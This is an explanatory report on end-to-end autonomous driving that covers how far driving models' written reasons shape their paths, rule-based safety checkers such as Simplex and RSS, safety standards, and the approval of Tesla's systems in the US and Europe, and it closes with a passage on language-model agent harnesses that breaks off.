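In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the stated decision moved the path by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 metres, or 14% to 19% of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a severe comparison because it removes everything in view, but the effect is also small in absolute terms. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes evenly to a stop over six seconds ends up 30 metres short of one that keeps its speed. The edits, which included changing a decision to stop into one to continue, moved the end of the path by only about 2 metres on average.

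The Alpamayo-R1 model tested was trained without reinforcement learning, and only one of the three changes to the meaning of its text had much effect on its path. All three affected Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same architecture but was trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened the link between text and path, although the text still has much less influence than the images.

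In AutoVLA, a model from another group, the text can match the driving without causing it. On one set of scenes, the model's path went to the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 cases. But when Manalu and colleagues negated the written decision or replaced it with one from another scene, the path moved less than 2 centimetres further than it did after a paraphrase. A freer rewrite moved the path about 20 centimetres. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and route instruction.

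Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, about what a coin toss would give. This figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the test measured only where the path ended. A car that moves left around a truck and then returns to its lane can end up on either side of where it started.

The test with erased objects gave clearer examples. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text giving a stopped truck as the reason to move right. With the truck erased, it generated text about moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

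Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, with questions about what caused a car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. A model's score did not predict how accurate its planned paths were, though with so few models, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

In August 2026 NVIDIA released the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, which it advertises as having "five tightly coupled outputs", including a trace that explains the decision. But NVIDIA says the trajectory still comes from the model's "internal representation", so the path may still not depend on the text. Manalu and colleagues did not test this model. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that NVIDIA shrinks the model from 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion for use in a car, where it runs beside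 a classical driving stack. The smaller model would need its own tests, and its text cannot explain a path that the classical stack produced.

A mismatch between the written reasons and the path could still be a useful warning, even if the reasons never influence the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies software that checks during the drive whether the two match. This is difficult because the text may refer to "the truck" while the path is only a list of coordinates, so the checker also needs the truck's location.

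### Tesla's Reality View

Tesla's version 15 shows the driver Reality View, a generated video of the drive as if from a camera above the car. According to the release notes, reprinted by Teslarati, it lets the driver "see and control" what the software plans to do, and one end-to-end visualisation replaces "all of the explicit model signals".

If the display accurately shows the planned path, a driver can see that the car is about to pull out around the truck and stop it, but the display doesn't explain why the software planned that move. Tesla has not explained how the video generator is connected to the driving network. If the truck is missing from the video, the driving network may have missed it too, or the generator may have failed to draw it. The generator could also draw a realistic truck from information that the planner does not use. An engineer would need to compare many displayed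 scenes with the car's actions to find out how far to trust the video.

### Debugging, liability and predicting failure

Engineers debugging a crash need to find a cause they can change. In the Tempe case, they used the log to find one, a rule in the code. With a single network, they can replay the crash with different elements changed, add similar scenes to the training data, and check whether the new version brakes. A written reason may suggest what to change first, but engineers have to confirm it by replaying the crash.

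A court or insurer needs a record that does not depend on the manufacturer's account. At a September 2026 event that Nikkei Business covered, the insurer Sompo Japan described paying victims first, then investigating the cause and recovering the money from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker. It also offers cover for accidents with no known cause. Victims therefore don't have to wait for an explanation, but the insurer still needs one to recover its money. Sensor recordings and a log of the planned paths would be better evidence than an explanation generated by a model whose training rewarded plausible explanations.

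Predicting future crashes is harder than explaining past ones. The rule in Uber's software applied to anyone whose label kept changing, perhaps including a person with a pram or a wheelchair. Similarly, once Pomerleau knew that ALVINN steered by a ditch, he could predict trouble on roads without one. Even a correct explanation of a single action does not give engineers a general rule like these.

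### Whether testing can replace explanation

One can reasonably argue that we can do without explanations of a learned driver's actions. Driving examiners judge learners by watching them drive, and people often give unreliable reasons for their own actions. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence of safety even to someone who knows nothing about its software. A company could test a network in millions of varied scenes and judge it by how often it fails.

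Judging a driver by tests works well for situations that are common in the tests. An examiner can assume that a person who stops for pedestrians at a crosswalk will also stop for them elsewhere, but Uber's software did not generalise in that way. Its crash record contained little warning either. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and Uber's car was the striking vehicle in only two. In one it hit a bent post, and in the other a human had taken over and steered into a parked car.

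An engineer who had known that changing an object's label deleted its history could have designed a test with a person pushing a bicycle. A false explanation would have led to the wrong tests, so explanations need testing too. A company that relies on written reasons should repeat experiments like those of Manalu and colleagues for each new version, because retraining can change how strongly the text affects the driving.

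## Rule-based safety checks around learned planners

A company that cannot explain why its learned planner chose a path can still stop the car from following a dangerous one. To do so, engineers put a separate checker between the planner and the vehicle's controls. The software repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. The checker tests the trajectory against a safety envelope, a set of explicit limits such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead.
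3. If the trajectory is within the limits, the car follows it.
4. If it isn't, a fallback corrects the command, brakes or switches to another path.

If a learned planner plans a path out around a double-parked truck, a rule-based checker calculates whether the self-driving car and an oncoming car could both still stop in time, and rejects the path if they couldn't. The checker can be much simpler than the planner because it doesn't have to find a good path or interpret a wave from the truck driver.

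### The Simplex architecture

The idea comes from industrial control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, which lets engineers install new control software while a plant is running. Engineers usually protected against failure by running several copies of a program and following the majority. This made upgrades awkward because new software had no effect if it was on a minority of the copies, and a bug in it brought down the system if it was on the majority. Simplex instead combines programs that behave differently but meet the same safety requirements.

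*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. A small checker lets the fast program reorder the items in a list but not change them, then checks that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

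There is usually no single correct steering command to check a planner's output against. Sha proposes accepting any command that leaves the system in a state where the simple controller can still keep it stable. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is sophisticated and the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

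*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and says the main difficulty is deciding when to switch. The instructor has to take over early enough to prevent a crash, but not so early that the learner never gets to drive.

Whether a car can stay safe depends on what other drivers do, so a safety checker for a car needs assumptions about their behaviour.

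### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns such assumptions into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give this minimum distance between a car and the one it is following:

minimum distance = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the lead car.
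- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking it expects from the lead car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the lead car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

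Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates by up to 2 metres per second squared until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 or more. The lead car brakes at no more than 8. The minimum distance is:

10 + 0.25 + 21² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

That is a gap of about two seconds. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

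| Changed assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Own braking of at least 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

A company can nearly halve the gap by committing its car to brake at 6 instead of 4, but passengers and drivers behind would have to tolerate harder braking.

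When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must keep to these acceleration and braking limits until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does so never hits the lead car from behind, provided that the lead car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the rules for following and braking are safe.

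When two cars approach each other, RSS adds their stopping distances. Suppose the self-driving car passes the truck at 8 metres per second while another car approaches at 10. Assume the oncoming driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, while the self-driving car takes half a second and brakes at 4. If both cars might accelerate at 2 before they respond, the oncoming car needs 35 metres to stop and the self-driving car needs about 14. The checker should reject any path that would leave them less than about 49 metres apart in the same lane.

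RSS is meant to keep a car from causing a crash. It cannot prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic has nowhere to go if another vehicle swerves into it.

### Safety Force Field and IEEE 2846

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method developed by NVIDIA. It gives every road user a "safety procedure", which for a car usually means braking firmly to a stop while holding its lane. The software calculates the space each vehicle would occupy at every future moment if it braked at any rate from that of its safety procedure to the hardest possible. NVIDIA calls this space the vehicle's "claimed set". Before two claimed sets overlap, the self-driving car has to carry out its safety procedure or do something at least as helpful.

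With the speeds and braking rates from the RSS example, the claimed sets would touch at a gap of 20² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The RSS distance is longer only because it includes the response time and possible acceleration. Nistér and colleagues leave these out of the basic rule and expect each developer to add a margin for them, so the two methods can give the same distance when one car simply follows another.

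The two methods differ more in merging. Nistér and colleagues calculate steering and braking together, which lets a car push slowly and diagonally into a congested lane. RSS uses separate forward and sideways distances. Nistér and colleagues argue that a method of this kind has to forbid the manoeuvre, because the car is briefly too close to its neighbour by both measures.

In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye accused NVIDIA of imitating RSS. The two methods share a lot, including the rule that right of way is "given, not taken". But Mobileye is a competitor, and NVIDIA dates its own mathematical paper to 2017, the year of the RSS paper.

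IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering organisation IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that any rule-based safety formula must include, but it does not choose between formulas. For a car following another, the required assumption is a limit on how hard the lead car might brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions include a maximum speed.

Choosing what limits to assume for other road users' behaviour is the hard part. In a presentation on the draft standard, IEEE (2022) cited a German regulation that lets developers assume a lead car brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. IEEE's review of research on pedestrians found average speeds of about 1.5 metres per second at crosswalks and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across an intersection, which is about as fast as the world's best sprinters. A car programmed to allow for that speed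 from every pedestrian could hardly drive past people on the pavement. The draft standard covers only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, and IEEE's working group excludes perception errors from its scope.

### Checkers in real cars

Waymo's validation layer is more complex than the checker in Simplex. Waymo describes it as a separate, "AI-based" system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A learned checker may be better at handling cases that cannot be reduced to a formula, such as whether the car may cross a solid line to get round a truck. But engineers cannot prove its behaviour the way they can prove a stopping distance. It may also be less independent than "separate" suggests, because Waymo says the driving model itself produces signals for validating its paths. Waymo does not disclose how often the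 layer rejects a path.

According to Nikkei Business, NVIDIA has two complete planners, a classical stack and a reasoning stack based on its Alpamayo model. Each generates a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one. In Simplex, the simple controller takes over only when something is wrong. NVIDIA's arbitration layer may also have to choose between two safe paths, which is harder than rejecting a dangerous one. Beside the truck, for example, the classical path might wait and the Alpamayo path might pull out. NVIDIA's presentation, as Nikkei Business reports it, did not include the selection criteria.

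comma.ai's checker has a narrower task. Commands from the computer that runs openpilot pass through a separate microcontroller before they reach the car. Its published code blocks steering and acceleration commands that exceed fixed limits, and cuts off openpilot when the driver brakes. The limits are meant to keep the car from changing course faster than a driver can react. But the microcontroller has no information about other vehicles, so it would let openpilot drive gently into the truck. It depends on the driver as the fallback, which is acceptable only at Level 2.

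Tesla may have a comparable layer, but Elluswamy's talks and the release notes for version 15 mention no independent checker that can reject the network's path. Comparing the results of the car's two chips would not catch a bad plan, because both run the same networks. Tesla could build a checker from the objects its network already lists, but that checker would share the network's perception errors.

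### What happens when researchers add a checker

In the most informative recent experiment, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues added a safety guard with five rules to TFv6, an end-to-end driving network, without retraining it (*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, 2026). The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all five.

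They tested the system in CARLA on 100 pairs of routes, with three runs of each. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard on the same road, but one used familiar objects and the other unfamiliar ones.

| Result on unfamiliar routes | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Pedestrian collisions | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
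| Vehicle collisions | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Over 300 runs, these percentages amount to about 36 fewer collisions. Most of the reduction was in collisions with fixed objects, which the guard could detect by radar when the network didn't recognise them. In one scene, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like an open road, and the guard stopped the car. The difference in vehicle collisions, about 14 against 10, could easily be due to chance.

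Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did not count needless interventions, but the results on familiar routes give some idea of them. The network completed 93.3% of those routes cleanly on its own and 92.3% with the guard. On Bench2Drive, another set of CARLA routes, adding the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. The failures with the guard may have been mostly delays, which are much less serious than collisions, but a robotaxi that often gets stuck is of little use. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the network's results without the guard on familiar and unfamiliar routes come from a public leaderboard, not new runs.

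*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tests a layer that checks and adjusts a learned planner's path. Over 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, even though the car drove further. The collision rate fell by nearly a third, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, which is still very high. When the researchers removed only the collision check for 36 routes, collisions rose from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. This suggests that the check helped, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in four.

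### When the guarantee fails

The RSS proof assumes that the car measures the lead car's position and speed correctly. If the lead car is travelling at 15 metres per second but perception reports 20, the checker will accept a gap of 40.4 metres when the car needs 51.3. If perception misses the lead car, the checker cannot test the gap to it. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the woman but predicted her path incorrectly, so a checker that used the same prediction might also have accepted the plan.

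Developers can reduce this risk by giving the checker its own sensors or detection software. Nistér and colleagues suggest calculating the limits three times, once from each of three perception systems, and allowing only the actions that a majority permit. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and recommends different algorithms or sensors, because copies of the same learned software tend to fail together. With such a checker, a car driven by a single network would again contain a small modular pipeline, though one that only has to find obstacles.

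Other drivers can also break the assumed limits. Suppose the lead car in the RSS example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. It stops in 5 metres less than the formula assumes. If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only its guaranteed minimum of 4, it hits the lead car at about 6 metres per second. Braking at 4.4 would have avoided the crash. When an assumption is violated, the safety proof no longer holds, but the cars don't always collide, because a real car can often brake harder than its guaranteed minimum.

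The fallback can be dangerous too. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, but the software hadn't detected that she was under the car. Stopping isn't always safe either. In one of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' tests, the network steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car because no allowed command remained. Stopping prevented a collision in the test, but on a real road an oncoming driver might not brake in time.

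This problem is easier for aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by using a fixed recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the aircraft and pulls up. No single manoeuvre works for every street. A car could instead use the approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), which checks the fallback while the system is running rather than proving in advance that it always works. The car would pull out round the truck only if it also had a checked path for returning to its lane or stopping safely. If a later plan failed the check, the car would follow the path it had already checked. The check would still depend on accurate perception and reasonable assumptions about the oncoming driver.

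Even a safe fallback is a nuisance if the checker triggers it too often. If a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles and the checker wrongly rejects a safe one once in 1,000 miles, about 99% of the checker's interventions are needless. Each needless intervention may surprise the driver behind. Looser limits would reduce needless braking but let more dangerous paths through. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this compromise because a car that assumed every vehicle ahead could brake arbitrarily hard would obstruct traffic. They want regulators to set the limits.

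*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes varying the safety limits with the learned driver's confidence. In early tests with small race cars, this method was as fast as the loosest fixed limits in familiar conditions and as safe as the strictest in unfamiliar ones. But a learned driver can be confident and wrong. If it mistakes a painted wall for an open road, its high confidence would loosen the limits when the car needs them, so a developer would still need some limits that don't depend on confidence.

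## Proving and certifying safety

A safety checker can come with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only situations its assumptions describe. Before a company removes the driver, it has to argue that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, and in many countries an authority has to agree. The car industry developed its methods for making this argument when people wrote all the software by hand.

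### From a hazard to a test

ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard for electronics and software, deals with hazards that arise when something malfunctions. Suppose a driverless car's camera freezes while a traffic light is green. The light turns red, but the software keeps receiving the old image and the car drives into the junction. Under ISO 26262, engineers handle this hazard in four steps (the time limit is illustrative):

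1. They rate the hazard's severity (up to 3), how often the situation occurs (up to 4) and how hard it is for a person to control (up to 3). A side impact can kill, cars meet traffic lights on most drives, and nobody is at the wheel, so this hazard gets the top rating on all three. That places it at D, the strictest of four integrity levels. If an attentive driver could normally brake in time, the control rating would be 2 and the level would be C.
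2. They set a safety goal, which is that no fault may cause the car to enter a junction on red.
3. They give each component a requirement. The perception software must report the light as "unknown" if the image is more than 0.1 seconds old, and the planner must treat "unknown" as red.
4. They test each requirement, for example by freezing the camera feed on a test bench and checking that the planner receives "unknown" in time.

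An auditor can follow these links from a hazard to the test that covers it, or from a failed test back to the hazard that remains unresolved.

With a single network, the chain usually breaks at the third step. Ordinary code can still detect a frozen camera, but no separate component identifies the light's colour, so engineers can only attach the requirement "stop at red" to the network as a whole.

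ISO 26262 also recommends measuring how much of the code the tests have run, because an untested branch of a hand-written planner may contain a bug. This measure is almost meaningless for a neural network, which does much the same arithmetic for every image. A test on a single picture of an empty street runs nearly all of the network's code but doesn't show how it responds to red lights.

Learned perception in a modular pipeline cannot be fully specified either, since nobody can write down exactly which pixels make a red light. But the problem is easier to manage than in an end-to-end system because the component's output is defined, so engineers can compare the answer "red" with a label.

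### Standards for failures without a fault

A car can also do the wrong thing when every part works as designed, for example because low sun washes out a traffic signal. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger such behavior and reduce the resulting risk. They also have to search for hazardous situations nobody has thought of, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

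UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many topics the case must address but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. It therefore does not rule out a single network, even though its principal author, Koopman, is one of the best-known critics of end-to-end driving. The standard also requires an independent assessment and continued measurement after launch. For example, if the case assumes that the car misreads at most one red light in a million, the company has to keep checking whether that is true on the road.

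ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence in vehicles. Engineers must specify and check the training data as they would a component. For traffic lights, a developer might specify that the data include arrows, flashing reds and temporary signals at roadworks, in darkness and rain. The developer would then have to show that the data meet this specification and test the trained model on separate recordings.

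None of these standards forbids a single network.

### Stopping at red lights in each design

Suppose a company wants to show that its car runs fewer than one red light in a million. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| | Modular pipeline | Structured end-to-end system | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting claims | Perception reports the right colour for the car's lane. The planner stops for every reported red. The brakes follow the plan. | Perception reports the right colour. A checker rejects any path that crosses the line on a reported red. The brakes follow the plan. | The car stops in every listed type of red-light scene, such as low sun, arrows and roadworks. |
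| Evidence | Labelled images, exhaustive tests of the stopping rule, brake tests | Labelled images, tests of the checker, brake tests, closed-loop tests | Closed-loop tests of each type of scene, replays with the light's colour changed, road driving |
| Main weakness | Situations outside the rules, such as a police officer waving cars through | The checker may depend on the same perception as the planner | Types of scene that nobody listed |
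| After retraining | Repeat the tests of the changed part and of the whole car | Repeat the tests of every learned part, but keep the evidence for the checker's rules | Repeat all the driving tests |

Unlisted scenes are also a problem for the first two designs, because their perception tests cover only recorded lighting conditions.

Dividing the system does not necessarily reduce the number of tests. In the modular pipeline, the risks of the separate parts add up:

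chance of running a red ≤ chance of a wrong colour + chance that the planner fails to stop + chance that the brakes fail

If the company allots half of the one-in-a-million total failure rate to perception, it has to show that perception fails at fewer than one in two million red lights. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n trials puts the rate below 3 ÷ n, so perception would have to handle 6 million varied red lights without an error. Testing a single network as a whole would take only 3 million. Using two redundant detectors, as in Mobileye's 2016 proof, could reduce the number needed for perception.

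Each test takes less work with a modular design than with an end-to-end network. Engineers can run recorded images through new perception software and compare its output with stored labels. They can test an end-to-end network in a similar way by checking whether its planned path stops before the line at a red light. But they would also need closed-loop tests, for example of what the network does when it has approached the light too fast.

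### The retraining problem

When a programmer changes one function in conventional software, engineers can trace what depends on it and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining can change all of a network's parameters, so its behaviour may change in scenes unrelated to the reason for the update. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of 100,000 test scenes and the new one in 8, with only 2 scenes in common. The new version fails less often overall, but it fails in 6 scenes that the old one handled.

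Evidence from the road has the same problem. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would need 69 weeks to drive the 275 million miles without a death that RAND's calculation requires. A company that releases a new version every few months would never collect that many miles on one version. It can argue that the versions are similar enough to combine their miles, but it needs evidence for that.

Regulators already treat a retrained network as new software. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a UN working document on artificial intelligence in cars. According to the summary, regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road, and a retrained version has to go through validation, verification and assessment again. The company then has to release it under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates.

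Modular designs can limit the repeated work. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces let engineers assure and update one module without doing the same for the entire system, provided the module meets its specification. But they warn that this approach reaches its limits as modules increasingly influence one another, because values that are each permissible at an interface can together cause bad behaviour. Even Uber's one-way pipeline in Tempe failed in a similar way, although perception passed on only valid labels.

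Waymo's design also has part of the problem, because joint training can change the encoder and decoder at the same time, and engineers have no specification for the vectors that pass between them. They can still test the readable objects.

### The developers' answer and the critics' doubts

Developers try to solve the retraining problem by testing each new version on a very large set of scenarios. They simulate old incidents, compare the new version's decisions with the old one's, and examine the scenes where the two differ. They then release the software in stages, first to employees or a small group of customers and later to everyone.

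These methods are good at catching common mistakes. If a company gives a new version to 1,000 cars that each drive 30 miles a day, they cover 420,000 miles in two weeks. If they have no injury crashes, the rule of thumb puts the rate below about 7 per million miles, a limit almost twice the human rate in Waymo's benchmark. A small release can therefore show that a version is much worse than human drivers, but not that it is better. Customers also do some of the testing. Teslarati notes that early versions of Tesla's major releases are "usually pretty rough", which is why Tesla limits them to its early-access group.

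When the network fails a scenario in a large test suite, engineers can add similar recordings to the training data until it passes. This improves the driving, but the scenario is no longer an independent test. The company therefore needs a separate set of scenarios that its training team never sees, and it has to keep adding new ones.

Part of Koopman's objection, as he told Yoshida, is that end-to-end learning takes "a lot less work to get the first 90% working", which makes it attractive to carmakers but "dangerous for safety". A new model may look better than the old one only because nobody has used it long enough to know its problems. This is a good reason to distrust impressive first drives, although it applies to any large software change.

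When an end-to-end system makes a mistake, replaying an edited version of the scene often reveals what caused the action. The next step, finding which training examples led to the mistake, is harder. Mauricio Muñoz, a senior research engineer at the research centre AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong becomes "just short of impossible". That seems too strong for the first step but is more accurate for the second.

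Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, complains that companies test too little. If a company claims that its car can do something, she says, it should be able to point to test results that support it. She also suspected that end-to-end learning was why Waymo cars had been filmed turning into oncoming traffic, but neither she nor other outsiders could confirm this because they did not know which software the cars were running.

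### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that NHTSA sets performance requirements and checks compliance afterwards. No federal standard includes a general driving test for automated systems, so a company can launch a driverless car run by a single neural network without first submitting a safety case to NHTSA. The agency can investigate defects later, as it is doing with Tesla's performance in poor visibility. States such as California also require their own permits.

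The Cybercab audit concerns a different kind of requirement. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some federal standards do not apply to a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The audit is not a finding that the car violates the standards.

Later in September, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). The hardest for Tesla to answer may be about a standard that requires a foot control to activate the main brakes, since the Cybercab has no brake pedal. Another concerns turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them.

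Tesla could have applied for an exemption. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) reports that an exemption lets a company sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, and that Zoox has used this route. NHTSA is rewriting the standards for brakes, mirrors and other equipment, but the existing ones remain in force. Tesla has answered the 21 requests, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of its answers.

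The questions Primary Ignition describes would be the same if a modular pipeline drove the Cybercab. Tesla could win this dispute without showing that its network drives safely, and even very good driving would not guarantee a win.

### Europe's vote on Tesla's supervised system

European countries require approval before a carmaker can sell a system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for driver assistance, and Tesla needs an exemption from part of it. Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets a national authority approve new technology that does not fit existing rules. The authority must show that the technology is comparably safe, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*.

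The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. Eleven other EU countries had recognised it by late November. EU-wide approval requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the Netherlands and the other eleven countries have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, just short of both thresholds.

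The committee's agenda for 15 December lists the request "with possible vote". TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* cites the Danish road authority as saying that, if the request is rejected, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end.

The public dispute over Tesla's system is mostly about driver attention and speeding. France has raised concerns about both, and Sweden's transport administration objected to a setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit. In a compromise with Germany, Tesla reduced the maximum from 50% over the limit to 10%. In these reports, no government objects to the system's use of a single network.

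RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents". That averages only 600 supervised kilometres per car, and the statement does not define "relevant". But in Europe an authority tests each update before release and can refuse it, which addresses the retraining problem.

### UN, British and Chinese rules

The UN rules for driver assistance assume that a human is supervising. In June 2026, countries at a UN forum adopted separate rules for cars that drive themselves. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules should take effect in January 2027. Under one international agreement, participating countries will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China backed the same rules under a second agreement, which has no such provision.

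The UN rules rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A company must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral".

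The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), asked manufacturers to outline their software architecture. This would show an authority how the system is built without requiring separate modules, though the authority would probably ask more about the testing if the outline showed only a single component.

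Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised car drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents. The Act sets outcomes and duties without prescribing a software design. In 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with smaller passenger pilots from spring 2026.

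China has separate mandatory standards for supervised and automated driving. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), the supervised driving standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers functions, data recording, carmakers' safety duties and driver training. The automated driving standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. Authorities will assess a company's capabilities, review its safety case and run confirmatory tests using a standard set of scenarios, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

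China's automated-driving standard specifies what a car must do in more detail than the UN rules, including how it should stop when something goes wrong. Such rules can indirectly affect the design. For example, a car that must reach the roadside after a serious failure needs a way to steer when its main computer stops working. But that backup could also run a single end-to-end network rather than a modular pipeline.

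### Harder, but possible

End-to-end systems are harder to certify than modular ones, but they can be certified. The UN, British and Chinese rules do not set a separate requirement for every step from camera to steering. Such requirements would rule out a single network. RDW has already approved Tesla's supervised system.

That approval does not settle the case for driverless cars, because the safety argument at Level 2 relies partly on a supervising driver. At Level 4, a company with a single network would need other evidence to replace the missing component tests. This would include closed-loop results for each type of scene, tests on scenarios chosen by outsiders, and road data broken down by software version. The company would also have to repeat much of this work after each retraining. An independent checker with its own detectors could reduce that repeated work, since the company could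 keep using the evidence for the checker when only the network changes.

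## The same choice in language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents must also choose between designing stages by hand and training on the final result. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model works inside a scaffold, hand-written code and prompts that divide the task into steps and provide tools and checks. Many researchers call the scaffold a harness, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as "a model plus a harness".

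### One bug, fixed two ways

Suppose a booking website rejects 29 February as a date of birth, and a user reports the bug. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, describe a fixed workflow that would handle the report as follows:

1. The language model receives the report and a list of the project's file names, and picks the files most likely to contain the bug. The workflow combines this list with a search for code that resembles the report, and keeps three files.
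2. The model receives only the headings of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the relevant ones.
3. It receives the full code of those parts and picks places to edit. The workflow repeats this step to get four sets of places.
4. For each set, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40 in total.
5. The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The workflow runs them on the original code and keeps one that does.
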